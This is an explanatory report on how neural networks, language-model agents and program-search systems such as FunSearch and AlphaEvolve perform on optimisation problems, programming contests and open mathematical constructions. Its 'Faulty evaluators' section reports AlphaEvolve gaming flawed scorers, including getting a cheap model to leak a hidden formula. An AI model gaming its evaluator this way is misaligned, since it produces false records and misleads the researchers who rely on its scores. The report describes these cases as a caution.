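The best rating at each level of compute followed the same curve on every board. It stayed flat near random play, rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, then flattened again at perfect play. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also fitted the curve to small boards alone, and it predicted the larger ones well, as it should if progress is smooth. He had wondered whether some amount of compute would bring a sudden insight, but no such jump appeared. Neumann and Gros found similar compute laws for Connect Four and Pentago in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

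A factor of seven per step is exponential growth, so by this law a 19×19 board would need about 280 million times the compute of a 9×9 board. The number of ways to fill a board with black, white and empty cells grows far faster, by a factor of about 129 million between 8×8 and 9×9 alone, so the networks clearly exploit structure in the game. Still, a smooth and reliable scaling law can imply that large instances are out of reach for anyone who relies on compute alone.

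Jones also found that training compute can replace compute used during play. With ten times more training compute, about one-fifteenth as much search per move was enough to reach the same strength.

### Real instances and the best human-designed solvers

Weissman and colleagues trained a new network for each size and tested it on the same kind of random instance. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCO*, removed both of these advantages. They took instances of eight NP-hard problems from competitions and public libraries, with up to 10 million cities in the travelling salesman problem, and gave each solver an hour per instance. Their score is a version of the optimality gap that can't exceed 100 per cent, and a solver that returns no valid solution gets 100. These are the average gaps on the harder half of the benchmark, in per cent, with the best method of each kind:

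| Problem | Largest instance | Human-designed solver | Best neural solver | Best language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 10,000,000 cities | 2.9 | 21.3 | 32.0 |
| Delivery routes for several vehicles | 30,000 customers | 6.7 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Largest set of unconnected nodes | 4,000 nodes | 2.7 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Smallest set of nodes adjacent to all others | 4,298,062 nodes | 0.6 | 100 | 5.7 |
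| Opening facilities with limited capacity | 2,000 facilities | 0.01 | 55.4 | 7.4 |
| Choosing a fixed number of such facilities | 498,378 sites | 0.3 | 100 | 70.6 |
| Scheduling jobs on machines | 100 jobs | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Cheapest network joining given points | 4,096 nodes | 0.5 | 13.1 | 5.8 |

LEHD, a network that builds tours city by city, had a reported gap of 0.72 per cent on a standard set of random instances in earlier work. In FrontierCO, its gap was 10 per cent on the easier travelling salesman instances and 77 per cent on the harder ones. Part of that 77 per cent comes from instances on which LEHD produced no tour, because it needs one pass through the network per city and can't complete ten million passes in an hour.

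Neural solvers have become much faster on large instances, but their solutions still worsen with size more quickly than those of the human-designed solver LKH-3. In a comparison of fast settings, LKH-3's running time rose from 0.2 to 5 seconds between 1,002 and 18,512 cities, and its gap rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent. The running time of LEHD, a neural network, rose from 6 seconds to 80 minutes, and its gap from 17 to 30 per cent. A newer network, SIL, took 27 to 41 seconds, but its gap rose from 0.8 to 5.6 per cent.

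On the easier travelling salesman instances, adding a trained network called DIFUSCO to 2-opt cut the gap from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, while LKH-3's gap was 0.03 per cent. Feng and colleagues also trained a graph network to solve the last problem in the table. It learned quickly when the points lay in a plane but made no progress on graphs without that geometry. This is a reason not to expect Weissman and colleagues' curves to carry over to problems without planar geometry.

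Unlike the neural solvers, the language-model agents write a solver program and improve it over 64 rounds. They beat the neural solvers on six of the eight problems. They beat the human-designed solver only on delivery routes, by 0.2 percentage points on ten instances, which is too little to mean much. Results also varied widely between agents. On those same routes, one agent's program had a gap of 6.5 per cent and another's had a gap of 27.5 per cent. All the agents ran on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, so their results are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

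### The dispute over greedy algorithms

Some of the strongest claims for neural solvers concern the maximum independent set problem, the third row of the table, which is to choose as many nodes of a graph as possible with no two of them linked. In *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber trained a graph network, in which each node repeatedly updates its state from its neighbours' states. Training rewarded large sets and penalized each link between two chosen nodes. They concluded that the method matched or outperformed existing solvers and could handle millions of variables.

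Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, objected to the baseline used to judge the network, a single slow algorithm run on graphs of at most 500 nodes. They tried a much simpler greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the node with the fewest remaining neighbours and deletes those neighbours. On random graphs in which every node has five links, it found sets 6 per cent larger than the network's. On graphs with a million nodes, it was more than 10,000 times faster.

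In their 2023 reply to that criticism, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber argued that sparse random graphs suit greedy rules unusually well and that real-world networks differ from them. They also changed the type of graph neural network and the size of the penalty. On graphs with three links per node, the improved version reached 94.7 per cent of the theoretical upper bound, matching the greedy rule. They conceded that a small gap might remain at five links per node. After they simplified a slow checking step, running time grew roughly as n⁰·⁸, compared with n¹·¹⁵ for the greedy rule.

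The reply answers the claim that graph networks can't match the greedy rule, but matching that rule was a low bar. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had pointed out that standard random-search methods reach 98.4 per cent of the same bound, and had suggested harder tests on graphs with more than 16 links per node, where good solutions are thought to split into isolated clusters. For very dense graphs of this kind, no known algorithm finds sets more than half the size of the largest. Nobody has proved that half is the limit, but it would be a more informative target for a neural network than anything in the original exchange.

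Later evidence supports the critics. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, compared newer learned methods with KaMIS, a classical solver running on a single processor thread. They mostly trained the networks on the same kind of graph as the test, so unfamiliar instances can't explain most of the difference. On graphs with an average of ten links per node, the best learned method fell short of KaMIS by 0.4 per cent at 100 nodes, 1.4 per cent at 1,000 and 2.0 per cent at 3,000. Density mattered more than size, as the shortfall at 1,000 nodes rose from 1.4 per cent with ten links per node to 12 per cent with 300. None of the learned methods could train on graphs of more than 3,000 nodes within the limits of the study, whereas KaMIS handled graphs of a million.

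### Satisfiability and the threshold at 4.27

NeuroSAT (2019), the best-known early attempt to solve SAT directly with a neural network, learned only from whether each formula was satisfiable. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi count it among the neural methods that could handle only fairly small instances. Recent work has mostly tested language models, often on random 3-SAT, where the ratio of clauses to variables controls the difficulty.

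A short calculation shows roughly where random formulas stop having solutions. Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions. This average drops to one at about 5.19 clauses per variable, which suggests a threshold near that ratio. The true threshold is lower, at about 4.27, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average. The change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable formulas becomes sharper as n grows.

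Formulas near the threshold are the hardest because they have few solutions or none, and a solver may have to make many further assignments after each guess before it reaches a contradiction. Well below the threshold, formulas have so many solutions that a search soon finds one, while well above it, a solver reaches contradictions after a few guesses.

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on about 5,000 random formulas, rewritten as a puzzle about ordering food for people with likes and dislikes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on the easy formulas but fell to about 10 per cent near the threshold. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model trained to write out long working before it answers, scored higher near the threshold than the others did on the easy formulas. Its working showed guesses,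 deductions and backtracking, much like a textbook solver's. But it also made slips, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses, and sometimes stopped searching before it had covered every case.

These formulas had at most 10 variables, and so at most 1,024 assignments. Exponential growth can't explain the models' failures at that size, since a person could check every assignment on paper. For the models other than R1, accuracy rose with the share of assignments that satisfied the formula, as one would expect from educated guessing.

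*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested larger formulas and found that ordinary accuracy can be very misleading. At 75 variables, most of the 12 models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy was close to 100 per cent below the threshold and close to zero well above it, rather than lowest in the middle region. The paper therefore uses pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal or clause, one satisfiable and the other not, and gives credit only when a model classifies both correctly. Under this scoring, always answering "satisfiable" earns zero and random guessing earns 25 per cent.

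GPT-5 got 79 per cent of the pairs right at 25 variables and 35 per cent at 50. But only about a fifth of its runs at 50 variables finished in time, so the 35 per cent must cover only the pairs it completed. If unfinished runs count as failures, its success rate was at most about 7 per cent. Most other models were below 20 per cent by 25 variables. On 2-SAT, where clauses have two literals and a fast algorithm exists, GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables. This suggests that the amount of searching matters as well as the number of variables to keep track of.

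GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the exact sizes at which it failed will not apply to its successors. But these failures occur far below any limit set by computational hardness. Both groups used MiniSat, an old solver, to find the correct answers, and it solved every formula easily.

### A limit on reasoning or on output?

Accuracy also falls sharply on puzzles that need very little search. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely at around eight disks. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts that the models also wrote less working once the puzzle became too large for them to solve.

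*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the test had measured models' ability to write out long answers more than their ability to reason. A short rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so adding disks makes the solution longer but no harder to work out. When the same kinds of model were asked to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This programming test was preliminary, and many textbooks include a recursive program for the puzzle, so some models may have remembered it.

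Output limits can't fully explain a collapse at eight disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, and at ten tokens a move, a plain list takes about 2,500 tokens, which is well within any model's limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), however, describes the required format as repeating the full sequence at every step. That would take more than 300,000 tokens, too many for most models of the time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* avoided this problem by asking for the solution in stages, and the models still failed at around eight disks.

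Compounding errors account for much of the rest. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 99.5 per cent, whatever the size of the puzzle. It then completes five disks 86 per cent of the time, seven disks 53 per cent, eight disks 28 per cent and ten disks less than 1 per cent. The success rate falls sharply even though the model's accuracy on each move never changes. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would let the model handle a little over three more disks at the same success rate. Real errors are not this regular, but the example shows that a sharp drop in the success rate is weak evidence of a sudden limit on reasoning. The same goes for SAT, where one overlooked clause can ruin a long search.

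Other evidence suggests that models give up when they near their output limit. *TopoBench* (2026) examined 900 attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at hard spatial puzzles. The attempts in which the model explicitly gave up were all at least about 22,000 tokens long and clustered near the maximum length. This differs from the shrinking effort reported for the Tower of Hanoi. However, harder puzzles lead to both longer attempts and more giving up, so length may not be the cause.

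In practice, a model rarely has to do all this without tools. Hazra and colleagues recommend using a solver for the search. A model that copied their clauses correctly into MiniSat would score 100 per cent, because MiniSat supplied the answer key. The model would still have to turn a problem stated in words into the right clauses, and R1 was weaker at this. Its search was orderly when it received a list of clauses but noticeably more muddled when the same formula was worded as a dinner order.

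## AI agents in optimisation programming contests

In a heuristic programming contest, entrants receive a hard optimization problem they have never seen and write a program that solves it as well as possible before a deadline. People have competed this way for years, and AI agents have entered under the same rules since 2025. FrontierCO also tested language-model agents that write programs, but it compared them with established solvers, while the contests compare agents with skilled people.

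### A contest task and how to win it

The Japanese company AtCoder holds 10 to 18 heuristic contests a year, each with about 1,000 entrants and one new problem. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) divides them into short contests of about four hours and long ones of one to two weeks.

In AHC006, a past four-hour contest, each instance lists 1,000 food delivery orders, each with a restaurant and a destination on a square 800 units wide. The program must choose 50 orders and find a short route that starts and ends at the central office and visits each chosen order's restaurant before its destination. It has two seconds, and there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the orders alone. A route of length T earns 10⁸/(1,000 + T) points, and AtCoder adds up the points over 100 instances.

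Many winning programs use simulated annealing. In a routing problem, the program starts with any valid route and tries small random changes, such as replacing one order or moving one stop. It keeps every change that shortens the route, and it keeps a change that lengthens the route by d with probability e^(−d/t), where t is a "temperature" that falls as time runs out. At t = 20 the program accepts a detour of 10 units 61 per cent of the time, and at t = 2 less than 1 per cent of the time. This means it can escape from a poor arrangement early in the search and settle into a good one later. Beam search, the other standard method, suits problems with a sequence of decisions. It extends many partial solutions one step at a time and keeps only the most promising.

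All the entrants know these methods, so the ranking depends on how well they adapt them and how fast their code runs. AtCoder fixes the range of instance sizes, so the contests measure solution quality but not how a program's performance changes as instances grow.

### Ratings on past contests

ALE-Bench, which the company Sakana AI built with AtCoder, lets AI systems enter 40 past contests. It works out where a system's final program would have ranked among the original entrants and converts that rank into a "performance" value on an Elo-like scale from 0 to about 3,500. The human average is 1,260. These are some of the 2025 results:

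| System | What it could do | Contests | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One answer, plus fixes for errors | 40 | 585 |
| o4-mini | One answer, plus fixes for errors | 40 | 841 |
| o3 | One answer, plus fixes for errors | 40 | 1,044 |
| o4-mini | Revise for four hours | 40 | 1,520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Revise for four hours | 10 | 1,198 |
| ALE-Agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | Try about 1,000 programs in four hours | 10 | 1,879 |

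Newer models generally did better, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score for a single answer rose by 459 points between the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and o3 in April 2025. Four hours of revision produced a similar or larger gain, adding between 448 and 679 points depending on the model. Widening ALE-Agent's search from one new program at a time to 30 raised its average score from 1,264 to 1,879 and its cost from $11 to $100 per problem.

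Later systems scored only modestly higher than ALE-Agent on the same ten contests. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports an average of 1,702 on the long contests, against ALE-Agent's 1,474. *KAPSO* (2026) reports 1,909 overall, 30 points above ALE-Agent. With so few contests, that lead could easily be noise.

AtCoder's official rating makes AI systems look stronger than their average performance, because it rewards a contestant's best results without penalizing the bad ones. After four hours of revision, o4-mini's rating was in the top 12 per cent of humans, but its average performance was only in the top 22 per cent. It reached a performance of 1,600 on a third of the problems, whereas people with similar ratings do so on more than half. The share of programs that run and give valid output is even less informative. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* data, it is 98 per cent for o4-mini and 96 per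 cent for the much newer Claude Fable 5.

### From 21st place to first

Past contests have a further weakness, which is that models may have seen the winning solutions in training. Imajuku and colleagues found no change in performance around the models' training cutoffs, and an AtCoder organizer who read the 12 best programs from the revision runs found no copying. But those checks covered the models of early 2025. Live contests avoid the problem, and AI systems have entered several:

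| Date | Contest | Length | AI entrant | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AHC047 | About 4 hours | ALE-Agent | 21st of more than 1,000 |
| July 2025 | World Tour Finals | 10 hours | OpenAI | 2nd |
| December 2025 | AHC058 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent | 1st of about 800 |
| July 2026 | World Tour Finals | 2 days | OpenAI | 1st |

The first of these results comes from Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Two months later, OpenAI's model competed against 12 of the world's best human contestants in Tokyo. It ran for ten hours without help and led for much of that time, but Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that Dębiak scored 1.812 trillion points and the model 1.655 trillion, a margin of 9.5 per cent. OpenAI, which also sponsored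 the event, did not reveal which model it used, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

AHC058 was the first major contest of this kind that an AI entrant won live. Entrants had to find the best order in which to upgrade machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. The organizers expected them to find a broad plan first and then refine it by annealing. The winner, ALE-Agent, also used annealing, but some of its random changes rebuilt large parts of the plan, which helped it move away from poor plans. Sakana AI puts the cost at about $1,300, including 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 calls a minute. The agent's record across contests was weaker, corresponding to a rating of 2,592, or 66th place among active users, while one of the human finalists in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists*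 (2026) is rated 3,281.

For the 2026 finals, the organizers chose a problem they thought would favour humans. OpenAI won anyway, by a margin that led Psyho to say it had "completely demolished human competitors", as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher described the system entered in the next day's algorithm event as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to scale up test-time compute.

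These results contain no long flat stretch, so they aren't step-like. They don't establish a smooth trend either, because they come from two companies, on four different problems, against competitors of very different strength. Also, an entrant's rank cannot improve once it finishes first.

### What a rank leaves out

The number of places a program gains from a higher score depends on how close the other entrants' scores are. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, had Claude Opus 5 write programs for past contests under several search systems with equal budgets. In AHC041, one system's program scored 0.7 per cent more than another's and would have finished 10th instead of 31st. In AHC015, one program scored 2.9 per cent more than another, but both would have finished fourth.

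Their own system would have won all seven of the contests they tried, at a cost of $100 to $200 in model use per contest. But contestants can keep improving their programs after a contest closes, and the best later entries are some way ahead of the original winners. With those entries included, the system would have come fifth in AHC015.

Raw scores are better than ranks, but they don't give the optimality gap either. In AHC006, the best program scored 5.8 per cent more than the one that would have come fourth. The scoring formula implies that its routes were about 7 per cent shorter, at roughly 3,300 units instead of 3,550, but the shortest possible length is unknown.

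Scores on a single problem can at least be compared over time. In AHC039, where entrants draw a polygon under certain constraints, a 2025 program by ALE-Agent would have come fifth. In January 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* started from a program based on that one, continued training a model on the problem itself, and scored slightly higher than the best human. By October, Farahbakhsh and colleagues had raised that score by 1.8 per cent. Yet a rival search system using the same model and budget as theirs fell slightly short of the January score, so the choice of search method mattered as much as nine months of progress.

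The gains in AHC058 are smaller still. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), also from October, reports a score only 0.2 per cent above January's. The programs may be approaching the optimum, or they may all be missing the same improvements.

Elo ratings can also look smooth for reasons unrelated to the problem. Suppose one entrant makes n independent attempts, another of equal skill makes m, and each submits its best. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the first entrant wins with probability n/(n + m), which corresponds to an Elo lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses this result as a baseline. Making ten times as many attempts gives a 400-point lead on any problem, whether the winning solution is better by half or by a millionth. Repeated attempts therefore produce a straight line of Elo against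 the logarithm of compute, even when the solutions have almost stopped improving.

Averaging can also smooth a curve. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) finds that the average performance of agents on 134 tasks fits an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of working time almost perfectly. The average would look much the same if performance on each task improved in jumps at different times.

### Seconds instead of ranks

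The 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, an international team event that allows any tools, provides an example with an absolute measure, solving time. The task was to map a maze from ambiguous clues using as few queries as possible. The winning team turned all its clues into one SAT formula for a solver, which became very slow on large mazes. Akiba (2025), a team member who works at Sakana AI, rewrote the code that produced the formula using the company's ShinkaEvolve system, which has language models repeatedly revise a program and keeps the better versions. After 320 trials costing about $60, the solving time had fallen from 2.86 to 0.44 seconds for mazes with 18 rooms and from 127 to 13 seconds for those with 24.

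The most useful change was an extra set of variables. The original formula directly encoded which door of one room connected to which door of another. The new variables represented which room each door led to, so the solver could settle the overall layout before matching individual doors. The team later applied the same idea by hand to other problems. Scores improved over the run with several clear jumps, which is consistent with single ideas making a large difference.

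With the original formula, six more rooms multiplied the solving time by 44, or about 1.9 per room. At that rate, a tenfold speedup would allow fewer than four extra rooms. With the new formula, the same increase in size multiplied the time by only 30, which suggests that the rewrite also slowed the growth. Extrapolating to 30 rooms gives solving times of about an hour and a half before the rewrite and six minutes after it. Two sizes are too few to establish a growth rate, but the estimate agrees with Akiba's report that 30-room mazes had become practical.

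### Do short contests favour machines?

In four hours, a person may try only a few approaches, while an agent can write and test a thousand programs. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the AHC058 problem, found that ALE-Agent had won through a huge number of trials, and judged that humans still reasoned better about one part of the solution. In ALE-Bench, ALE-Agent's performance was 2,285 on short contests and 1,474 on long ones. This gap exaggerates the agent's weakness on long contests, because it had four hours even on problems for which people had a week or more.

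Liu and colleagues gave four agents much more time, up to 100 million tokens a session, on 14 open-ended problems, including AtCoder tasks. The agents often beat the 400-point baseline at first, but in the pooled results all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. By contrast, leading human contestants in seven contests of 10 to 14 days gained more from later doublings of their time than from earlier ones. In AHC014, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then levelled off within runs of up to three days, and the ten best humans eventually overtook them.

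Part of the contrast arises because Liu and colleagues selected the humans by final position, which favours those who improved late. Contestants could also see their rivals' scores during the contest. Neither advantage explains why the agents slowed down. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach and then only refines it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' results fit that explanation. When their agent had stalled, starting a fresh session with access to the earlier attempts made further improvement more likely.

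Six of the seven contests that Farahbakhsh and colleagues' system would have won were short. The seventh, AHC025, gave people more than eight days, and the system would have come first in the original contest and third with later entries included. One contest is weak evidence, but it shows that a long format does not always keep humans ahead. The 2026 finals also suggest this, although they lasted two days, which is much less than two weeks. Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score.

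## Program search for new mathematical constructions

An agent in a programming contest repeatedly writes, scores and revises a program. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind applied the same cycle to open problems in mathematics, where a construction that scores above the record is a new result. Many of the records are years or decades old, so the new results can be compared with an earlier trend.

### How the loop works

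Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In two dimensions, for example, a cap set can't contain all of (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1), because they add up to (3,3). The four vectors with only 0s and 1s form a cap set, and no larger one exists in two dimensions.

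The same recipe gives a cap set of 2⁸ = 256 vectors in eight dimensions, but larger ones exist. The largest six-dimensional cap set has 112 vectors, and joining each of them to each of the four vectors in a two-dimensional cap set gives 448. Mathematicians had reached 496 with a more complicated combination. Nobody knows the maximum size beyond six dimensions.

FunSearch works on the problem like this:

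1. The researchers supply an evaluator, which checks that a set is a cap set and returns its size, and a seed program. The seed program ranks all 6,561 vectors with a priority function, goes down the list and keeps every vector that doesn't complete a forbidden trio. At first the function gives all vectors the same priority. If the program then takes them in dictionary order, it ends up with 256.
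2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the priority function, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them into a prompt with the worse one first. The prompt ends with the heading of a new version.
3. A language model writes the new version.
4. The evaluator runs the program. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set, and otherwise stores it with its score.
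5. The stored programs belong to separate populations, so that one early success can't take over the whole search. Every so often, FunSearch wipes out the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a top program in a surviving one.

The language model, Codey, had no special training for the task, and getting the results took on the order of a million samples. The best program produced a cap set of 512 vectors, about 3 per cent more than the old record.

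Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. At that rate, a researcher would need 24 runs for an even chance of at least one success. An experiment of two million programs on a related problem cost an estimated $800 to $1,400. If a cap-set run cost about the same, each success cost $28,000 to $49,000 on average.

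FunSearch was more reliable on the related problem of finding "admissible sets", which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. In three of five runs it found a complete set that raised the known growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184 per dimension; the proven ceiling is 2.756. The researchers then noticed that the winning program treated the coordinates symmetrically. Restricting the search to symmetric sets let them find a much larger one, with 3,003 vectors, in two of five runs.

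The FunSearch researchers also gave the problem to a strong SAT solver, split into 1,024 parts that each ran for at least 50 hours. Without hints, the solver found only the smallest of five target sets, while FunSearch found four. FunSearch can describe a large symmetric set in a few lines of code, whereas the solver has to assign a value to every variable. In another comparison, the researchers replaced the language model with random edits. After more than 50 million programs, that version was still at least 240 vectors short of the 3,003-vector target.

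### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Google announced AlphaEvolve in 2025 and used it to find a matrix multiplication algorithm and speed up its own AI training. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of code instead of a single function. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that it needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch needed millions. They mostly had it write search programs, each of which gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

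The four authors, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried 67 problems and reported on all of them, even those they attempted only briefly. That makes the study unusually useful, since most papers on program search show only successes. A count of the individual entries gives:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Improved on an earlier published value for at least one size or version | 23 |
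| Matched the best known value, at least for small sizes | 27 |
| Fell short of it | 8 |
| Looked for a counterexample to a conjecture and found none | 3 |
| Had no clear earlier value to compare with | 6 |

The 23 is a generous figure. It includes problems on which AlphaEvolve improved one size out of many, and two on which the earlier construction was a formula meant for very large sizes. On the other hand, several of the 27 matches were on solved problems, where a match was the best possible outcome. These are some of the improvements:

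| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the distribution of a sum of two random numbers flat (1 is perfect) | 0.8892 | 0.961 | 8.1 |
| Sets of integers with many sums but few differences (exponent) | 1.0598 | 1.1219 | 5.9 |
| Largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns (volume) | 1.77 | 1.81 | 2.3 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 | 1.8 |
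| Smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes (side) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 | 0.6 |
| Lowest peak for the distribution of such a sum | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | 0.4 |
| Splitting numbers into two halves so that no difference between them is too common | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | under 0.001 |

Across 15 problems with clear before-and-after figures, the median change is a little under 2 per cent. Percentages aren't strictly comparable between problems, but most of these gains are small.

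AlphaEvolve fell far short on some problems. In one, the goal is to find the longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which the sum along any evenly spaced selection (every second term, every third term and so on) stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 before slowing down, and 380 after a hint about the structure of good sequences. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a hint to use a SAT solver might have helped more.

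### What more compute, better models and advice contributed

Georgiev and colleagues measured the effect of compute on the lowest-peak problem. They ran AlphaEvolve with 2 to 20 parallel threads, repeating the experiment 10 to 100 times at each setting. With 20 threads it beat the old record much sooner than with 2, but used more model calls in total. They did not fit a scaling law to the results.

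A stronger model needed about half as many calls as a cheap one on this problem, but it cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model was therefore about 7 to 15 times more cost-effective, and many of its runs beat the old record for a few dollars. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that mixed in a cheap model did better than runs with strong models alone, possibly because its odder suggestions added variety.

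Advice from the researchers often mattered more than either. For one kind of Nikodym set, AlphaEvolve on its own found only constructions much larger than the best known. When the researchers told it that a smaller size was possible, without saying how, it immediately found far better ones and eventually matched the best known size to leading order. On another problem, it beat the record only after they gave it code for a classical construction. It also did consistently better when an expert on the problem used it. The 23 improvements are therefore the joint work of the system and the researchers, and a later system that starts with better advice can look stronger than it is.

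### Faulty evaluators

A search that tries thousands of programs will find mistakes in the evaluator as readily as it finds good constructions. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted, the evaluator had to estimate an integral numerically. AlphaEvolve kept producing very irregular functions on which the estimate was wrong, and got impossibly high scores.

In another case, AlphaEvolve had to find the lowest possible share of triangles in a graph for every edge density. The evaluator joined AlphaEvolve's 100 points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. The true boundary bulges upwards between certain points, so straight lines between them pass below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points to make the area between the lines and the boundary as large as possible, and scored better than the proven optimum. The researchers replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold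 for every graph, and the search then converged on the right curve.

In another experiment, a guessing game, AlphaEvolve could ask a cheap language model simple questions about a hidden function. AlphaEvolve found a way to phrase its questions that made the model output the function's formula.

The second of these errors was easy to spot because the true answer was known. On an open problem, a false record may look like a real one unless someone checks it with exact arithmetic. This matters most when records differ only in the later decimal places.

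### The kissing number in eleven dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions and 12 in three. In eleven dimensions nobody knows the exact number, and the best known lower bound has risen several times.

*Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31* (2016) lists 582 as the lower bound in dimension 11. The record was 592 when AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025. Georgiev and colleagues credit Ganzhinov with earlier improvements in dimensions 10, 11 and 14. In *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, the Finnish research institute HIIT says a researcher's three new bounds ended 20 years without progress, and contrasts them with the single bound found by AI.

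Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes the next advance, which came from a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and read each other's notes. After slow progress on the kissing problem, one agent submitted a construction on 8 April 2026 that was far better than any before it, except that its spheres overlapped very slightly. Ordinary computer arithmetic was not precise enough to check it, so the organizers had to improve the evaluator overnight. Other agents then reduced the measured overlap from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰ and rounded the coordinates to whole numbers. By 11 April they had a valid arrangement of 604 spheres.

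The 2026 revision of the table in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) still lists that figure. The proven upper bound is 868.

The record rose by 11 from 2016 to 2025, then by another 11, or 1.9 per cent, in about a year. By the AI Impacts method, the second rise is a discontinuity of roughly eight years, just under the ten-year threshold for a substantial one. But the 20-year drought suggests that the record had already stood still for many years before 2016. If so, the earlier rate was lower and the jump would pass the threshold.

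People have made larger improvements in other dimensions without any search. Cohn and Li raised the records in dimensions 17 to 21, which dated from 1967, by 3 to 12 per cent. The old arrangements used vectors with an even number of minus signs in certain positions. Switching to an odd number gives an arrangement of the same size with gaps that leave room for more spheres. Cohn and Li's proof needs no computer calculations.

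AI systems that don't write programs have also set kissing-number records. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports new records in every dimension from 25 to 31, found by a system that fills in a table of the angles between spheres.

### Later systems on the same problems

Developers of newer systems have mostly compared them on a few of AlphaEvolve's problems. The most popular is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) presents the Sakana AI system that also sped up the maze-mapping formula, and emphasises how few attempts the system needs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) and *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, which introduces TTT-Discover, both describe systems in which a small model keeps learning while it works on the problem.

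| System | Sum of radii | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 | not given |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.635863 | not given |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.635983 | passed AlphaEvolve within 150 programs |
| ThetaEvolve | 2.635983 | used a model with 8 billion parameters |
| TTT-Discover | 2.635983 | used a model with 8 billion parameters |

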